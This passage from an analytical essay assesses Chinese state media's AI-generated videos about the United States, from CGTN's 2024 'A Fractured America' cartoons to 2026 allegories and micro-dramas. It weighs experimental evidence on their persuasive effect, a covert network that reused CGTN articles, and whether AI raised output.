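Little of this applies to "A Fractured America". The United States was not among the 19 countries, and Mazzocco notes that Europeans and North Americans were still far less likely to favour China after watching the videos. More importantly, the clips worked by presenting the Communist Party as a source of growth, stability and competent leadership, while the three cartoons criticise the American model without offering an alternative.

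The TikTok experiment by Incerti and colleagues is a much closer match because it tested real Chinese state media clips on about 8,600 Americans. Each participant spent four minutes in an app that imitated TikTok. Some saw state media clips, including CGTN's, some saw pro-China influencers, and the rest saw only unrelated videos. Four-fifths of the participants could skip videos, and the others had to watch everything.

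The researchers had predicted that both kinds of pro-China video would improve opinions of China. Among people who could skip the videos, the influencers raised favourability by 0.21 points on a four-point scale, while state media lowered it by 0.09. The drop was the same size among people who had to watch, but that group was so small that the drop could be due to chance. State media clips also left viewers angrier than the unrelated videos did.

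The clips that did most damage to China's image tended to criticise the United States or show off Chinese power. Coverage of protests against President Trump in Washington, perhaps the closest match to CGTN's episode on strikes, was associated with a fall of 0.23 points. The figures for single clips are uncertain, because each participant saw several clips, which may have influenced one another's effects, and only four results survived a strict correction for testing so many. The worst result came from a clip of a Chinese policeman trying to control monkeys on a country road, which is hard to explain as a reaction to anti-American propaganda.

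These results seem to conflict with Osman's view that attacking the United States is easier than praising China convincingly. In the experiment, admiring videos of Chinese cities, trains and electric cars did best. But influencers made those videos, and Incerti and colleagues could not separate the effect of the message from that of the messenger. The same praise from CGTN might have done worse, at least among Americans.

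If the results apply to the cartoons, watching an episode would have made Americans like China very slightly less. The researchers estimate that each additional minute of state media lowered favourability by 0.05 points. The results may not apply, because the participants knew beforehand that they might see material from the Chinese government, while someone who came across a CGTN cartoon might not have recognised the name. The researchers also left out videos that were not about China, so they would have excluded all three episodes.

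More importantly, opinion of China may be the wrong thing to measure. An American might finish the second episode more suspicious of arms makers and also more annoyed with Beijing. This viewer would count as evidence of a backlash in the TikTok experiment, but the video would have worked according to VOA's theory of cognitive warfare, in which the aim is to turn Americans against their own institutions. Testing that theory would require asking viewers about Congress, the economy or their willingness to vote, but the study's main questions were about China.

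A study of Russian propaganda is more relevant to that question. According to Incerti and colleagues, researchers found that exposure to a Russian influence operation on Twitter during the 2016 American election had no discernible effect on attitudes or behaviour. The operation was covert and did not use AI cartoons, but it was a foreign attempt to influence Americans in an election year, and the study looked at exposure outside a laboratory.

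If CGTN used AI to write the scripts, that probably didn't make them less convincing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises experiments in which AI-generated content influenced people's beliefs at least as well as non-expert humans did and, in some studies of written text, as well as experts did. In one experiment, people changed their answers to trivia questions by 17 percentage points after interacting with AI systems, compared with 9 points after interacting with other people. But these experiments mostly used written text or conversations. In a conversation, an AI system can respond to what a person says, whereas a cartoon has the same script for every viewer.

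Incerti and colleagues point out that small changes in attitude can add up if people see such material repeatedly. The three known episodes of "A Fractured America" last less than four minutes in total, about as long as a single session in their experiment.

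## What the series showed about Chinese state media's use of AI

"A Fractured America" is good evidence of how Chinese state media were using AI in early 2024, although the size of its audience is unknown. The evidence suggests that the series was one step in a gradual build-up that had started years earlier and would have continued without it, rather than a turning point when a national broadcaster began openly using AI video to influence a rival country's public. CGTN did, however, combine existing practices in a new way.

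### The build-up to March 2024

Xinhua introduced news-writing software in 2015 and its first AI newsreader three years later, as *It Might be Technically Impressive, But It's Practically Useless to us* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) recounts in the background to its interviews at five leading Chinese news organisations. According to the China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese journalism, the Communist Party's Central Committee urged the media in 2020 to use AI to improve their content and to spread the Party's message at home and abroad.

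In July 2023 China Media Group, CGTN's parent, launched an AI model called CMG Media GPT. The broadcaster supplied the training data, and a Shanghai laboratory supplied the algorithm. Colville explained in *China Chatbot 01*, a newsletter on Chinese media and AI, that the model could generate scripts, voiceovers, images and newsreaders, which is enough to make a whole video. That same month, *MediaGPT* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) described a language model for Chinese media developed by researchers at a Xinhua laboratory.

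China Media Group first publicly tested its model in February 2024, with a cartoon series about classical Chinese poetry. The animation news site Cartoon Brew reported that the producers had used AI at every stage and that there would be 26 seven-minute episodes. The broadcaster said the model had halved production time. But by mid-2024 only six episodes had come out, and Colville suspected early problems.

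Regional outlets also used AI against the United States. iChongqing, part of the city of Chongqing's international communication centre, used AI newsreaders to present its anti-American explainer videos. The China Media Project traced one of these newsreaders to Zhongke Wenge, a company that says it also works for Xinhua, state television and the Party's propaganda department. The project's researchers made their own video with the company's software in under 15 minutes. Their report dates from 2024, so the Chongqing newsreaders appeared at about the same time as CGTN's series and may not have come first.

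In March 2024, Chinese state television broadcast nearly 20 news reports with AI-generated footage, according to Xiao and colleagues. They also give an average of one to two a day, but that would be at least 31 in the month. It is unclear whether their total includes CGTN's three cartoons. Xinhua released its AI song about American debt the same month, with the line "with dollars in hand we can dance around", which Osman quotes. Two state outlets released AI-generated work about the United States within weeks of each other, which suggests that they were responding to the same instructions or the same new tools.

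CGTN could plausibly have made the series with its parent's model, but nobody has shown that it did. Colville wrote in mid-2024 that the model had been inactive for four months and was still in development, which makes its use in the series slightly less likely.

### A novelty announced several times

CGTN's contribution was to release AI-made stories in English about American life under a national broadcaster's name. That combination is the best argument for calling the series a turning point and the basis of VOA's claim that it was a first.

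Later observers made similar claims about other videos. Kuş and Aksu, in *How New Strategic Communication Tactics are Reflected in the Media*, called a CGTN song of April 2025 "a unique example" of AI video in international communication. DFRLab's *AI, memes, and hashtags* (2026) announced "a new era of state-sponsored discourse" after a Chinese parody about Venezuela, and did not mention the cartoons of 2024. Each of these videos differed from earlier ones in some way, but the repeated claims of novelty suggest that the change was gradual and that the 2024 series had not become the precedent against which observers judged later work.

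CGTN's behaviour also suggests that the series wasn't a turning point. It stopped after three known episodes, much as the poetry cartoon stopped after six, and its next AI video to attract wide attention came more than a year later.

### Songs, robots and martial arts

That video was "Look What You Taxed Us Through", which CGTN published on 3 April 2025, the day after President Trump announced new tariffs on imports. It is a song of two minutes and 42 seconds in which an automated female voice complains to Trump on behalf of American consumers: "Groceries cost a kidney, gas a lung." In *Robots, fraught consumers star in China AI videos mocking tariffs*, Slodkowski and Li describe humanoid robots dancing in burned-out streets and a woman staring at an empty fork. Time reported that the video closes with quotations from the Yale Budget Lab and the Economist. The 2024 scripts had cited only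 a Gallup poll.

Xinhua's English-language video brand released "T.A.R.I.F.F." at the same time. In this science fiction film of three minutes and 18 seconds, an American official named Dr. Mallory orders a robot to impose ever higher tariffs. Industrial production rises at first, but then unemployment and living costs rise. The robot concludes that it is harming the people it was built to protect, and destroys itself and Dr. Mallory.

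By 2026 Chinese state media had moved on from American households to American power abroad. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, China Central Television (CCTV) posted an English-language parody of a popular meme song about American military interventions. In February Xinhua released a music video about Trump's threat to take over Greenland, in which a bald eagle in military uniform sings "Anything I want, I'll get it." In March it made an 18-second animation about Trump's summit with Latin American leaders. In it, an eagle promises a group of doves protection behind a large shield, which then becomes their cage. The Chinese embassy in the United States posted the animation on X, according to Munoz and Saltman's *Chinese embassy mocks “Shield of the Americas” in AI video*.

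The most ambitious of these works is a five-minute allegory of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. CCTV published the video, which is in the style of *wuxia*, or Chinese martial-arts fantasy, on 18 March. In it, the White Eagle controls trade in a precious ore that passes through a narrow valley, and has the leader of the Persian cats killed. The cats fight back with cheap wooden birds, which the eagle shoots down with costly golden needles. According to China-US Focus' *CCTV Makes an Anti-War AI Animation* (2026), the eagle also attacks a school full of kittens. Both sides exhaust themselves, while a caravan of merchants finds another route and stops accepting the eagle's currency. No animal represents China, though Zheng's *How China's propaganda is spinning the Iran war* (2026) interprets the merchants' detour as a veiled advertisement for the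 Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure and trade links abroad.

| | Length | Humour | AI label | Language and apparent audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Fractured America" (CGTN, 2024) | Just over a minute per episode | Some wordplay | Caption on the first episode only | English, mainly for viewers abroad |
| "Look What You Taxed Us Through" (CGTN, 2025) | 2 min 42 s | Comic throughout | In the title and the caption | English song with lyrics in English and Chinese, addressed to Trump |
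| "T.A.R.I.F.F." (Xinhua, 2025) | 3 min 18 s | Absurd premise, earnest dialogue | In the online description | English, for viewers abroad |
| Iran war allegory (CCTV, 2026) | About 5 min | Satire, with scenes of grief | On the title card | Mandarin, mainly for viewers in China |

The longer videos show that producers could now sustain a story with AI, though the 18-second eagle video shows that they did not always want to. The change in humour is clearer. The 2024 narrator mostly lectures, with an occasional pun, while the later videos have a comic premise that viewers can enjoy without agreeing with it.

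State media also became more confident about labelling AI content. In 2024 CGTN put a small notice in the corner of one episode and then dropped it. A year later it made the notice part of the joke: "Warning: Track is AI-generated. The debt crisis? 100 percent human-made." *How AI-Generated Allegory Functions In Digital Propaganda* (Andreas, Putra and Maulana, 2026) records an AI label on the title card of the Iran allegory, which appeared in a CCTV column devoted to AI tales. By then China's labelling rules of September 2025 covered AI-generated content in general, so CCTV may just have been complying. Since 1 September 2026, regulators have also required a prominent label on every episode of AI micro-dramas, a popular format of very short episodes made mainly for phones (刘 and 常, 2026, *AI短剧火到海外，千亿赛道凭“新”突围*).

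### Popular at home, uneven abroad

The change of audience makes it harder to argue that Chinese state media made steady progress towards influencing Americans. DFRLab found that CCTV's English-language Venezuela parody received 2.1 million likes in China but barely any organic attention on X. The Iran allegory was in Mandarin and full of references to Chinese literature and Hong Kong cinema. According to Zheng, it received nearly a million likes within hours. Chen reported in *White eagles and Persian cats* that Chinese users began making their own sequels.

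The allegory reached English speakers because an X user added subtitles and reposted it. The Associated Press reported in April 2026, in an article carried by 1News, that this copy passed one million views within days. The user's copy of a film made for Chinese viewers apparently did far better on X than a video CCTV had made in English. Two videos are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast suggests that a good story can matter more than the choice of language.

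In the same article, Shi Anbin, a professor of communication at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says AI-generated "infotainment" is becoming routine. He expects it to be more effective at persuading young people around the world to accept Chinese viewpoints. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says state media are experimenting because they are under pressure to be appealing, and that the message "clearly resonates with increasingly larger audiences".

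Shi's argument is plausible where it concerns attention. Andrew Chubb, who studies political propaganda at Lancaster University, told the Associated Press that the Iran film was "hardly even like propaganda" and seemed more like historical fiction. A viewer who would skip an editorial might watch the film to the end. But neither Shi nor Wang offers evidence that anyone changed their mind, and many viewers may already have agreed. Alicja Bachulska, a China analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations, made the narrower claim to Zheng that AI makes official narratives more palatable to local audiences. The Chinese figures support her claim better than they support one about the world's young people.

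American officials take the threat more seriously. In cables quoted by the Associated Press, the State Department warned that foreign messaging campaigns carried on digital platforms by state-controlled media "pose a direct threat to US national security" and fuel hostility towards American interests. The quoted passage is about foreign state media in general, not AI or cartoons. The department assumes that such campaigns affect attitudes, but the article gives no evidence that they do. The videos could still legitimately concern diplomats, especially in countries where many people already distrust American power, but a million views of the fable about cats is not enough to establish a security threat.

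### CGTN reports without CGTN's name

In August 2025, *Falsos Amigos* (Fulde-Hardy, 2025), a report for the research firm Graphika, described a covert network of 11 website domains and 16 accompanying social media accounts that reused CGTN's English-language articles. The operators almost certainly used AI tools to translate and summarise the articles, probably to disguise their source, and published the results in English, French, Spanish and Vietnamese. They also used AI to produce logos and text for different audiences, including young people in Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe.

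This is nearly the opposite of "A Fractured America". In 2024 CGTN used AI to make new material and put its name on it, whereas the network's operators used AI to remove CGTN's name from existing material. The savings also differed, since the operators needed no reporters and, apparently, few translators.

The accounts attracted no organic following, although the operators bought Facebook advertisements and some of their X posts appeared among the top search results. The lack of a following is consistent with Graphika's wider review of AI in covert campaigns and with Microsoft's low estimate of their impact. Fulde-Hardy judged that the operators were very likely in China but could not identify them, so there is no basis for saying that CGTN ran the network or knew of it.

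Open and covert promotion can also overlap. Fake accounts on X promoted CCTV's Venezuela parody, according to DFRLab. An AI label on a video does not show viewers whether the accounts sharing it belong to real people.

### From occasional cartoons to a production system

By October 2026 China Media Group was treating AI video as a regular part of its production. On 18 October it launched a platform for making and releasing short dramas and animated series in several languages, according to CGTN's *CMG launches multilingual AI production platform at Shanghai event* (2026). At a short-drama conference in Shanghai that day, the group also started a project to develop AI that helps assess scripts, and its Shanghai office signed a partnership with the Pudong district government, according to Yicai's *CMG全国中短剧精品共创计划在上海启动* (2026). These steps are stronger evidence of a lasting commitment than the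 three cartoons were, though the launch doesn't show that the platform is being used.

CGTN had just released *The Queen's Sword*, which it calls its first AI micro-drama. CGTN (2026) announced it on 2 October, describing it as made with AI from start to finish and intended for international communication. It is about Fu Hao, a queen and military commander of the Shang dynasty about 3,000 years ago, and her husband, King Wu Ding. CGTN promises viewers war, romance and "insights into the wisdom of national governance". With the drama, CGTN is trying to make China attractive, which Osman considered harder than criticising the United States, although the Bronze Age setting lets it avoid most of the difficulties of defending the present government.

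On 12 October CGTN (2026) announced that the drama had reached 45 million views. This is the broadcaster's own figure, and the headline and summary do not give the platforms, the countries or how long someone had to watch to be counted. It is unclear whether the total includes trailers and excerpts. CGTN (2026) had released the fifth episode only two days earlier. If the views are spread over five episodes, the average is nine million each, and someone who watched all five counts five times.

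Commercial productions offer a comparison for CGTN's viewing figures. Xinhua's *China's AI short-drama boom* (2026) reports more than four billion views for *Armed into the Song Dynasty*, a 1,000-episode series in which modern soldiers travel back to medieval China. That is about four million views per episode. *Guixu*, a science fiction series by a single creator, reached 100 million over 12 episodes, or about eight million each. CGTN's average would therefore be high but believable, especially since early episodes tend to attract the most viewers. The comparison also shows how easily view totals grow within China, so the 45 million cannot be treated as a foreign audience without a breakdown by country.

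### Did AI raise output?

Ajder and Gorman argued in 2024 that AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, and evidence from China's commercial drama market supports this. According to Xinhua, China's broadcasting regulator counted about 550,000 micro and short dramas in the first ten months of 2026, 17 times the total for all of 2025, and more than 94 percent of them were AI-made. Xinhua reports that a premium AI drama costs about a tenth as much as a live-action equivalent, while figures reported by 刘 and 常 imply about a fifth. Output probably could not have grown so fast without AI.

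State media differ because they do not depend only on what viewers will pay for. The Party can order more videos, and the government can fund them whatever they cost. A senior manager told Xiao and colleagues that Chinese news organisations "cannot afford to lag behind or ignore AI", because innovation is national policy. Yet all 17 journalists in the study felt that most AI technology was remote from their routine work. An organisation under such pressure has a reason to make AI videos and label them prominently, even if they save it nothing.

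Funding and competition changed at the same time as the tools. In May 2026 Shanghai announced support for AI micro-dramas, including help with renting computing power, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai to support quality development of AI-powered micro dramas* (2026). Yicai Global's *China's State-Owned Broadcasters Turn to AI Dramas* (2026) attributes the broadcasters' growing output to their rivalry with short-video services. All three changes could have led to more state videos in 2026 than in 2024, and each could have strengthened the others.

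A count of AI videos could not separate these causes, because some of the videos may have replaced cartoons that people would otherwise have drawn by hand. Researchers would need to compare everything an outlet published before and after it adopted the tools, along with its staff hours and spending. If finished minutes per hour of work rose sharply while budgets and instructions stayed about the same, AI would be the likely cause. If output rose only in line with spending, the budget would explain it better.

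China Media Group could measure AI's effect on output more fairly than any outsider because its channels share the same leadership. If some language services received the new platform months before others, with no extra money, they should produce more programmes at first, and the rest should catch up once they had it too. The group would need to count completed programmes rather than announced ones, since it said AI had halved the production time of the poetry cartoon that stopped at episode six.
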